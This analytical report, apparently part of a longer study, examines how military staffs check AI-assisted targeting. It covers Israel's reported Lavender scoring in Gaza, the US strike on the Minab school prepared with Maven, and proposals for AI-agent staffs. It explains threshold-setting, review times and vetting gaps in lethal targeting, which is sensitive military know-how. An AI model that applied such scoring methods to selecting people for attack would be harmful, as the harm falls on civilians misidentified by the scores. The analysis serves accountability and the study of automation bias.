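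The adviser in the experiment gave no reasons for its answers. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For a map detection, the original image and its date might be a more useful explanation than a fluent paragraph on the model's confidence, because they give the analyst something new to check.

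### From a weapon crew to a staff section

A staff usually has more time than either crew had. It can delay a target, send another sensor or telephone the unit that wrote a report. But a long planning cycle can leave little time for each item. At the rate one targeting officer gave for Maven, each target gets 45 seconds, less than the minute the Patriot crew had. (Kahn and colleagues say early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to review a target were probably wrong.) A commander who wants staff officers to use the extra time has to limit how many items each person reviews.

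Adding reviewers helps only if they look at different evidence. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a certain kind of error one time in ten. All three will miss it one time in a thousand if they work independently, but one time in ten if the second and third accept the first reviewer's conclusion. On the Vincennes, three other members of the watch supported the report of a descent, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. An intelligence officer, a lawyer and an operations officer who all open the same record in Maven are in a similar position unless one of them goes back to the source.

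The crews also had a narrower task than a headquarters staff. They had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and the right answer to that question usually becomes clear soon afterwards. A staff produces many estimates, target lists and orders that build on one another, often with no single correct answer, and it may never learn that its summary left out an important report. Experiments with aircraft pictures are therefore weak evidence of how well officers judge a course of action.

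Errors of omission are probably a larger danger for a staff than these cases suggest. Both crews acted on a threat that was not there, and the cadet experiment could measure only mistakes of that kind. Staffs risk an omission when a classifier misses an object, or when a language model fails to raise an issue, as with Donovan and Taiwan. Answering first helps prevent omissions only if the person searches the original material, or lists the main issues, before opening the machine's output.

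More accurate software may make people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Someone who has reviewed 500 correct detections has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. A headquarters could counter this in training by adding false detections and deleting some real ones, then counting how many of these errors its reviewers catch. The Patriot crews had received little practice of this kind, since their training had not focused on false alarms.

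## Israeli target scoring in Gaza

In April 2024, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a targeting process in which people checked a machine's output for less time than the Patriot crew in Kuwait had. Their accounts appear in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published jointly with Local Call. The officers had served in the war that began when Hamas-led militants attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and killed around 1,200 people. They said a program called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza by how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked some 37,000 people. The Israeli military denies using Lavender in this way.

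### The officers' account

The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Analysts first had to verify a man's rank, find out where he lived and confirm that he was there. After October 7, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. Israel had no list of the junior members because it had not routinely tracked them.

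Lavender produced the list of names. A second program, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), marked buildings. A third, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered the family home.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names from Lavender by hand and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. According to the officers, the army then let them adopt the program's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. A senior officer identified as B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm from the voice that the target was a man, because the armed groups' military wings have no women. This check could not reveal that Lavender had marked the wrong man. B. said that most errors arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone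 else.

The army also limited how many civilians a strike could be expected to kill. One officer put the limit for a junior militant at 15, and another put it at 20. B. said that this limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. On several occasions, the army authorized strikes on battalion or brigade commanders that were expected to kill more than 100 civilians. By comparison, an American general who had helped run the campaign against Islamic State told a magazine in 2021 that his limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

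The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One said that mass strikes on junior militants lasted only a week or two, because the army wanted to save bombs. But the approval to rely on Lavender came after about two weeks, and another officer said that everyone on its list was added to the tracking programs only some weeks later. It is therefore unclear how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked under this procedure. The figure counts only the people marked, not the strikes or deaths that followed.

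### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gave its fullest official reply in a statement published in June 2024 and last updated on October 19, 2026 (IDF, 2024). It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database for cross-referencing existing intelligence and denies that it is a list of people eligible for attack. It says the Gospel suggests objects that an analyst might investigate. An IDF spokesman had earlier said that every target needs approval from an intelligence officer and a field commander, according to SpaceWar.

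| Part of the work | Officers quoted by +972 Magazine | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | Lavender scores people and the Gospel marks buildings | Both tools point analysts to relevant information |
| Checking a candidate | About 20 seconds for a junior militant | An analyst examines the evidence independently, and an authorized intelligence officer approves |
| Weighing civilian deaths | A fixed limit for each rank | An individual assessment for each strike |
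| Deciding to strike | Permission followed from the list, subject to a check of expected civilian deaths | An operational commander decides after hearing legal and other advice |

In both accounts, software processes information first and a person reviews it afterwards. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) calls the accounts "at least partially consonant" and says the main question is whether anyone analysed and vetted the names between those steps, before passing them to the team that handled strikes. The military describes its rules, whereas the officers describe what they did under pressure. Both accounts could be accurate if units departed from the rules, but outsiders cannot compare the rules with what units did without the strike records.

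### Public evidence and unnamed witnesses

Some of the evidence comes from public statements by Israeli officers. In a 2023 lecture, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that rated people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, and added that people make the final decisions. The army had first used the tool in Gaza in May 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) studied the presentation and believes the tool was either Lavender or another program built on the same technology.

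That lecture is hard to reconcile with a statement quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, in which the military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. The military may have stopped using the tool, or it may not regard a similarity score as a prediction. It has also described its automation in different ways. In November 2023 it acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The following month, OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military's claim that the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment rapidly while reducing civilian casualties.

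Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that Israel had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 in one day in May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that this compares rates of nominating targets and does not show a similar rise in strikes. Much less is known about how the Gospel works. Human Rights Watch, relying on press reports, says that it marks the family homes of suspected militants, military sites such as tunnels, and "power targets", which are civilian structures attacked to shock the population.

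Unnamed officers are the source for the 20-second reviews, the 90 percent figure and the casualty limits. The Guardian also reported these claims, but it is not an independent source because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with it (Fortune, 2024). A later NZ Herald report drew on interviews with more than a dozen people. People familiar with the military's practices told its reporters that the army had greatly expanded the number of civilian deaths it would accept. This supports the general claim about limits, although some of the same people may have spoken to both sets of journalists.

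Later publications often repeat this evidence without adding to it. In June 2025 a UN special rapporteur wrote that Israel had developed Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" to generate lists of targets. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) treats her statement as confirmation, but the passage it quotes contains no new evidence of how officers used the systems. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote that information about Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli analysts.

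The documentary *Naza*, by Abraham and Rachel Szor, presented new testimony in September 2026. Its title is a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The Irish Times' *‘You hack her phone, then you kill her’* (2026) reports that 24 soldiers and intelligence officers speak in it anonymously. The Times of Israel's review, *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*, objects that they discuss different subjects and so do not all corroborate one another. Only one of them supports the film's claim that the military planned a strike expected to kill 500 civilians. Abraham replied in The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026) that the Guardian, which produced the film, gave its editors access to the raw material and that the identities and cases had been verified.

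On October 1 the Israeli military denied ever planning a strike expected to kill anything close to 500 civilians. Ynet's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* reports that the military also said its binding directives had never automatically authorized strikes with a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior militant. Jewish News' *IDF accuses ‘NAZA’ Gaza documentary of ‘distorting facts’ over civilian deaths* reports that the military based its reply on publicly available material and one representative's notes from a screening.

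The military argues that intelligence officers see only the early stages of targeting. *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion piece in The Jewish Chronicle, develops this argument and says that the film mistakes estimates of civilian harm for decisions to strike. It also reports the Guardian's reply that the witnesses included people involved in operations and final authorization. The military's argument somewhat weakens the claims about casualty limits, since commanders and lawyers may have intervened at a stage the witnesses never saw. It does much less to weaken the claims about the 20-second review, because the officers did that review themselves.

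More witnesses may now be reluctant to come forward. The Irish Times reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ordered the attorney general and the Shin Bet security service to identify the interviewees and prosecute them.

In a widely quoted figure from 2026 about another system, the arms company Elbit said that its Tzayad command software had detected 850,000 "real-time intel targets" between October 2023 and the end of 2025. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher, cites the number when asked about Lavender and the Gospel in *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, an interview she gave with the computer scientist Rainer Rehak. But Elbit later explained that it meant processed operational data, not enemy targets or strikes, according to *850,000 Marked* in Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah.

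### From features to a score

A scoring system reduces many facts about a person to one number. Human Rights Watch thinks the tool in the lecture used positive-unlabeled learning. Developers begin with records of people whom the military already regards as militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, a mix of civilians and unidentified militants. The algorithm finds features that are more common in the labelled group and gives them weight. Because nobody knows whether most of the unlabelled people are militants, the developers cannot calculate the error rate from the data alone. Somebody has to investigate a sample by hand, which is why the check of several hundred names mattered so much.

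In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, gave examples of features for such a "target machine": belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. Nobody outside the military knows exactly which features Lavender uses. A simple hypothetical system might give 40 points for the shared group, 20 for the phones and 15 for the addresses. A militant avoiding surveillance might score 75, but so might a teacher whose neighbourhood chat includes a militant and who has fled her home twice and borrowed a relative's phone. War makes cases like hers more common, so a system tested in quieter years may not have been validated for wartime conditions.

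A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team said that the team counted employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives" in the training data. If so, the system learned to treat some civilians' communication habits as suspicious, and would have extended the mistake to other people with similar habits.

Once everyone has a score, the software can rank the population, and the threshold determines who appears on the list. For example, an invented population of 200,000 people might include 10,000 members of an armed group.

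| Threshold | People listed | Members listed | Non-members listed | Share of list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3,100 | 3,000 | 100 | 3% |
| 80 | 7,000 | 6,300 | 700 | 10% |
| 70 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 33% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 5,000 names, of which 3,300 are civilians. Most members score above 80, while civilians, who outnumber members 19 to one, become much more numerous at lower scores. A person who scores in the seventies here has only about a one-in-three chance of being a member. However, a threshold of 90 excludes 7,000 of the 10,000 members.

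Suppose a commander approves the system after a sample at threshold 80 shows 90 percent accuracy. If someone later lowers the threshold to 70, the approval still stands, even if a third of the list is then wrong. B. described a similar change in Gaza. On days without enough targets, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine's list included police officers and civil defence workers. At its peak the list had 37,000 entries, of which 3,700 would be wrong at the reported 10 percent error rate. If the threshold was lower at that point than when the staff took their sample, the true number was probably higher.

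### Decisions made before any single case

If the officers' account is right, senior judgment shaped these strikes mostly through general settings. An analyst who opened a file had 20 seconds to answer one question. By then, someone had already decided who counted as a militant, where to set the threshold, how many errors were acceptable, how long a review should take and how many civilians a strike could kill.

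Fewer than 90 percent of the people on the list may have been lawful targets. The staff reportedly checked the sample for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. The military's own rules allow attacks on members of an organized armed group and on people who take a direct part in hostilities. A member of the police could therefore be affiliated with Hamas without being a lawful target under those rules, and the officers do not say how the staff classified such cases.

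One officer defended the short reviews by saying that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time in war. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort judgment, but longer reviews were also possible. At half an hour per name, 100 analysts working ten hours a day could have reviewed all 37,000 names in less than three weeks. That would have delayed strikes, and a commander could have weighed the delay against the errors prevented.

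Reviewers can also spend more time on doubtful cases. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) proposes two thresholds for tasks such as matching records. The system accepts cases that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. Automatic acceptance would break the IDF's stated rules for targets, which require an independent examination of every case. But a headquarters could require a longer review for names that score near the threshold, where errors are most common.

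A casualty limit replaces a judgment about each strike with a comparison between the expected civilian deaths and a fixed number. Sarah Harrison, a former US Defense Department lawyer quoted by Arab News, said that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate in some strikes and clearly not in others, so nobody can set a lawful number for a whole category of targets. The comparison also requires a reliable estimate of who is in the building. B. said that in the first week officers "didn't really count people". Human Rights Watch found that the military monitored evacuation partly through phone masts, and warned that dead batteries and damaged networks could make an occupied area look empty.

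(A limit is a maximum, however. Rehak says in the interview that a limit of 15 to 20 meant the system was configured to cause at least 1,500 deaths for every 100 targets, but many strikes may have killed fewer people than the limit allowed.)

Pressure for more targets may have influenced all these settings. B. said that superiors "really shouted at us" to produce more. A later +972 investigation traced the pressure to the cabinet, according to a summary in *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu*, an article by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber whose title calls the Israeli army genocidal. The article says that two days into the war, the chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, and Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000.

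Senior officers did not choose every general setting. One of +972's sources said that he added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said. He said that nobody at a high level made such decisions.

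## The strike on the Minab school

The American strike on a school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, began with an outdated database entry, not with a score like the errors the Israeli officers described. On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. American intelligence records still described the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. US Central Command had prepared its targets with the Maven Smart System. No published account shows that an AI system chose the school on its own. Officials have described an old mistake that passed through a database, software and several groups of people without anyone correcting it.

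### The death toll and the evidence

Estimates of the dead range from just over 150 to nearly 200. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war, identified victims by name from dozens of sources and recorded at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives Amnesty International's count of 156, including 120 children, and Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 teachers. The lower figures are better documented, but Airwars describes its own as a minimum. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, 170 to 264 pupils were in the school, most of them girls aged seven to twelve.

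The military has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, ordered the inquiry and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. Outsiders know its contents mainly through two Bloomberg investigations, which the Los Angeles Times carried in June and September, and through reports by CNN and The New York Times. All of them rely on unnamed officials, some of whom may have spoken to more than one outlet, so the reports corroborate each other less than they appear to. The satellite images are stronger evidence, because commercial companies took them and anyone can buy and examine them.

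### A base that became a school

In 2013 the school building and the neighbouring Guard base were part of one compound. By 2016, Straight Arrow News reports, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch, assembly rows and play markings on the ground. The school operated openly. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers and others came from local Baluch families, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

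American targeting records did not reflect these changes. The main database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, is responsible for it. The data the agency passed to Central Command included "target coding" that labelled the school building as a military target, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

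The same database feeds both the target lists and the no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. One wrong entry could therefore both make a building available as a target and keep it off the no-strike list. If Maven takes the blue outlines on its map from MIDB, as seems likely, an officer who looked at Minab would have seen no blue outline around the school.

The Pentagon has known about the database's weaknesses for years. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. Its replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is meant to automate more of the updating. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that both systems are in use,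 but that the full move to MARS is years behind schedule and authoritative targeting data still come from MIDB.

Even with a new database, a person or program would still have had to compare the Minab entry with a recent image and decide that the entry was wrong. A transfer that only copied old records into MARS would have copied the mistake too.

Keeping such records current takes a lot of labour. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update the system by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand old targets there. They collected new satellite imagery, and updating the critical information took more than a year. The agencies therefore knew well before the war with Iran how to update a country's records and roughly how long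 it took.

### The analyst's note

In 2019, an intelligence analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed changes at the Minab site and commented on them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The Los Angeles Times reports that the comment never reached military commanders. At least two of the systems analysts use to comment on imagery have historically lacked such a link, so the problem lay partly in the systems. The New York Times had earlier reported that the analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person.

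The analyst did the hard part of the job by noticing the mistake. The failure was in the clerical step of correcting the record, which nobody seems to have been responsible for. In a small office, the person who spots a mistake can walk over and tell the person who keeps the file. Here the observation and the record were in different systems, probably run by different offices, and the analyst may have assumed that writing the remark was enough.

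Reviewers looked at the building several more times over the following years and left the database entry unchanged. A July letter from Senator Kaine's office goes further, saying the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". If that is right, the reviews may have made things worse, because an entry that several people have reviewed looks more reliable than one nobody has opened, even if none of them asked what the building was now used for. For example, a reviewer whose task is to confirm coordinates could do so correctly and still leave a school listed as a target.

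The age of the images does not fully explain the failure either. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used imagery that nobody had updated in seven years. That dates it to about 2019, when the walls had been up for about two years and the play markings were visible from space. If the figure is right and the image was sharp enough, the officials had a picture of a school. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's report that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. The label may therefore have been older than the wall, and the image newer.

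### Maven and the first day's targets

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express, summarizing Bloomberg's reporting, says negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before the attack, so staffs had only days to assess and approve the targets.

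The Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists, which includes judging how each target serves the operation's objectives, used to take staffs hours. With Maven, much of this work took several minutes, the Los Angeles Times reports.

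This speed applied to listing and ranking targets. Checking whether a building still matched its entry, which requires a recent image and someone to look at it, got no faster. A staff could have used the saved hours for that check, as Colonel Bell's brigade at Fort Polk says it used its own for war-gaming. The officials describe no such shift at Central Command, where the shorter preparation seems to have allowed a longer list. Even if 99 percent of the entries behind 1,000 targets had been correct, ten would have been wrong.

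Central Command used AI throughout the campaign. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Claude, the language model inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to earlier reports cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Pentagon later said that 13,000 targets were hit in the first weeks. Cooper has said that AI helped his staff process vast amounts of data, and that people made the final decisions on what to strike and when.

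A model that "suggested" a target may have ranked sites from an existing database or found a new target in an image. The accounts of Minab fit ranking, since the site was already in the database and staff put it into Maven. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites unnamed sources who said that people had made the error. They are probably right about where the false label came from, but the software may have helped keep it from being corrected by moving the site up a list so quickly that few people had a reason to open the file.

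### Who was supposed to notice stale data

Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, according to officials involved in the inquiry. The officials could not explain why. A plausible reason is that Maven combines more than 150 sources on one screen. Someone who sees an image, an intercept and a database entry side by side could easily assume the software has compared them.

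The result resembles an error of omission. An analyst who believes the software checks the age of the data will take the absence of a warning as evidence that the data are current, even if the software makes no such check.

Palantir told reporters that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the information. They added that users of tools like Maven often understand them differently from what the contract says. Palantir employs several former senior officers to keep the software running. Some of them know the product well and work at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, in the same building as the people who, according to the officials, misunderstood it.

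Palantir's answer may be contractually sound. But it also means that nobody was responsible for the check the staff relied on, since the company had not promised it and the staff thought the software was doing it. A section chief might have exposed the gap before the war by asking a Palantir engineer what Maven does when an entry is ten years old.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work said the functions look for facts that would disqualify the target and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review may have missed". The person said they had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers. The functions will help only if they can reach evidence that the old entry did not contain. In MIDB alone, they would have found a consistent description of a naval facility, so they would have needed the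 2019 remark, a recent image or a public map. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with websites such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. The Pentagon introduced an AI project along these lines in late June.

### The warnings that commanders reportedly set aside

CNN's account differs from Bloomberg's on whether the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets carried alerts about old data. Three people told CNN that it did, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. Common Dreams adds that the commanders received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted", and one source told CNN that it was "obviously old info".

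The officials Bloomberg cited, by contrast, said that confidence in the military label stayed high as the target moved from one group of reviewers to the next, and that staff were waiting for a warning from Maven. Both accounts could be true if commanders saw a general warning about old Iranian records while the analysts and lawyers who handled Minab saw only a file that looked complete. It is also unclear whether CNN's "platform" is Maven or a separate system. If it is separate, the alert may have appeared there while staff were watching Maven.

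An alert about age has limits even when people read it, because it shows only how long ago somebody updated an entry, and most old entries for military buildings are probably still right. If hundreds of Iranian targets carried the same alert, a commander could not tell from it which of them had become a school. He could cancel, check or accept them all. With an order to strike at once, the easiest choice was to accept them all, along with an unknown number of errors.

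Analysts had tried to update the records before the war but ran out of time. Aydogan reports that they began with mobile sites and those that posed the greatest threat, and left fixed sites for later. This order makes sense if the main fear is missing the target, since a missile launcher can be moved overnight. But a building's use can change, and a strike based on an outdated record can then hit the intended coordinates and kill the wrong people. Ranking sites by the harm a mistake would cause might have put a building in the middle of a town much nearer the top of the list.

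### Optional vetting

Target vetting was the procedure best suited to catch this error, because it tests the intelligence itself. Bloomberg reviewed a non-public edition of the joint doctrine, revised in April 2026, that is weaker on vetting than the Army's targeting manual. Under that edition, the joint-force commander may start vetting as an "optional process" once a command has assembled its target list. Officials then review any disagreement about what a target is and any new imagery. Both would have mattered at Minab, where an analyst had in effect disagreed with the target's label and newer images were available.

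A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" for a commander to skip vetting before the opening day of a campaign. According to The Decoder, Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it started this vetting process. Either it did and the vetting missed both the 2019 remark and the school, or it skipped the one step meant to look for them. The answer is presumably in the unpublished report.

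Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also blamed a shortage of people, saying that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism and that as early as 2017 he could hardly find anyone to fill the posts. This weakens the idea that commanders could simply have ordered more checks. Vetting needs people who can tell a barracks from a classroom block in an overhead image, and training them takes longer than a week.

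Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders traditionally review a target before a launch. At Minab these reviewers seem to have all relied on the same label for the building, so their approvals added no new evidence about it.

### The civilian-harm team

The Pentagon once had people whose job was to ask about civilians near a target. The Biden administration built up this work after an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified. About 200 people worked on it at one time, some with long experience choosing targets. ProPublica describes one adviser, Bryant, as a former special operations targeting specialist whose supervisor had been a strike-team targeter and a UN war crimes investigator.

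Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of the programme. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that the cuts removed roughly 90 percent of the staff across several teams and left fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts, according to Straight Arrow News. A US official told NPR that commands also had to pay for such analysts from their own budgets (*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*).

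No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this to the shortage of staff and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. The decision may have mattered more, because even a team of ten would not have seen the site without access to the target list. Such reviews were never mandatory but had become routine in recent years. They included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, judging whether civilians were likely to be there and proposing ways to attack with less risk.

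The officials Bloomberg cited were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about Minab. It might have, because the team's task began with the neighbourhood. That gave its members a reason to look for schools, which targeting staff had less reason to do when they were looking for naval buildings. Finding the time would have been difficult. At half an hour per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours. One person would have needed 50 ten-hour days, but ten people could have done it in five, which was perhaps just possible before the attack.

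### The inquiry and the official positions

Some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of the damage assessment, which establish whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target. The third stage is a full review of the imagery and other intelligence, usually by the DIA. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN) that nobody had ordered this review by early July. His sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A year earlier, a third-stage DIA assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

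A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the independent inquiry replaced the third stage and that the two could not run together because the DIA was one of the agencies involved in the strike. It is reasonable to worry about the DIA judging its own data. But CNN's sources also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. Targeting cells were still choosing Iranian targets from the same databases and could have used a plain account of what had gone wrong.

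The investigating general submitted the findings to Central Command in April. On May 19, Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The official who spoke to CNN attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff they intended to hold the report until after the November midterms at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both chambers of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release. As of November 22, the government had still not stated the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a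 Russian news report that draws on The Atlantic.

The Pentagon says publicly that the investigation continues, and an administration official added that the United States does not target civilians. Airwars reports that by June the government had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a Guard base. Cooper has promised Congress transparency, and in October his command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş* reports that Cooper also told Congress the school stood on an active Guard missile base. If he did, his statement is hard to reconcile with the images of a walled-off school and with the naval label in the American records. Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, but in July he said he doubted that anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

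The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reached a much harsher conclusion in September. It found that American forces had not taken every feasible step to confirm what the building was, and it judged this lapse worse than negligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that two American strikes that day, at Minab and at a sports complex in Lamerd, amounted to the war crime of indiscriminate attack. The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. Cooper had told a senator in May that his command was investigating no reports of civilian casualties other than those from Minab, according to Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026).

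### Which check would have stopped the strike

Several people could have kept the school off the list, at different times and for different amounts of work.

| Check | Who could have made it | Why it might still have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the entry in 2019 | The analyst, together with whoever maintained the entry | The maintainer might have wanted more proof than one remark |
| Examine a current image before the war | An imagery analyst | Someone who expects a naval base may see one |
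| Hold back targets with old data | The commander | Hundreds of sites may have carried the same warning |
| Map the civilian surroundings | The civilian-harm team | One person could not cover 1,000 targets |
| Compare the entry with public maps | Software, with a person to review mismatches | Maps can be wrong or out of date too |

Making the correction in 2019 would have taken the least effort and kept the school off every later target list. Of the checks still available to planners in the week of the February 2026 attack, looking at a current image probably had the best chance of catching the error, because the walls, the entrance and the soccer pitch were all visible from above.

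How the analyst made the check would have mattered, because someone who has just read "naval facility" may take rows painted on the ground for a parade square, much as the Vincennes crew, expecting a fighter, misread a climbing airliner. A better procedure would hide the label, ask the analyst what the building appears to be, and compare the answer with the label. If they differed, the target would come off the list until somebody resolved the mismatch. The 2019 remark shows that a correct observation may not be acted on without such a rule.

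Checking 1,000 targets at 20 minutes per image would take about 330 hours, or roughly 17 hours each for 20 analysts. A section chief alone could not have found that time within the operation's schedule, but a commander could have asked for another two days, shortened the list, or limited the check to fixed sites with old entries. Senior judgment could most plausibly have changed the outcome at this point. If CNN's sources are right, commanders did make a judgment there and chose speed.

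The planners had reasons for their choice. The plan depended on surprise, and officers and equipment might have left the Guard's buildings after the first explosions. A two-day delay could also have given Iran time to strike first. These reasons apply best to sites that the planners knew were in use. For a building described by a ten-year-old entry, they had little basis for estimating how much they would gain by striking or lose by waiting. They could have attacked the confirmed naval buildings on the first day and left the doubtful one until someone had checked it.

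## Two proposals: a staff of AI agents, and a test of fit

The XVIII Airborne Corps, Colonel Bell's brigade and Central Command all added AI to staffs that kept their familiar sections. Two recent proposals go further. The first would rebuild the staff around AI agents and keep far fewer officers. The second, from Pfaff's August 2026 monograph, is a test of whether a given mix of people and machines suits the fight it is in, and it does not prescribe a staff structure.

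### Three designs for a staff of agents

In the CSIS study *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) argue that the staff system inherited from Napoleon's France is too large and too slow for a war in which both sides use AI agents. They describe three replacements, each based on a different scholar's account of how groups produce knowledge.

The Networked Staff, which borrows from the French theorist Bruno Latour, is closest to the present arrangement. Each section shrinks and gets its own agent. A few intelligence officers work with theirs on what the enemy might do. The result goes straight to the fires agent, which picks areas to attack, checks them against ammunition stocks and drafts the artillery's tasks. Officers review the agents' conclusions before the commander sees them, which takes time. The design may also fail if an enemy breaks the links between agents.

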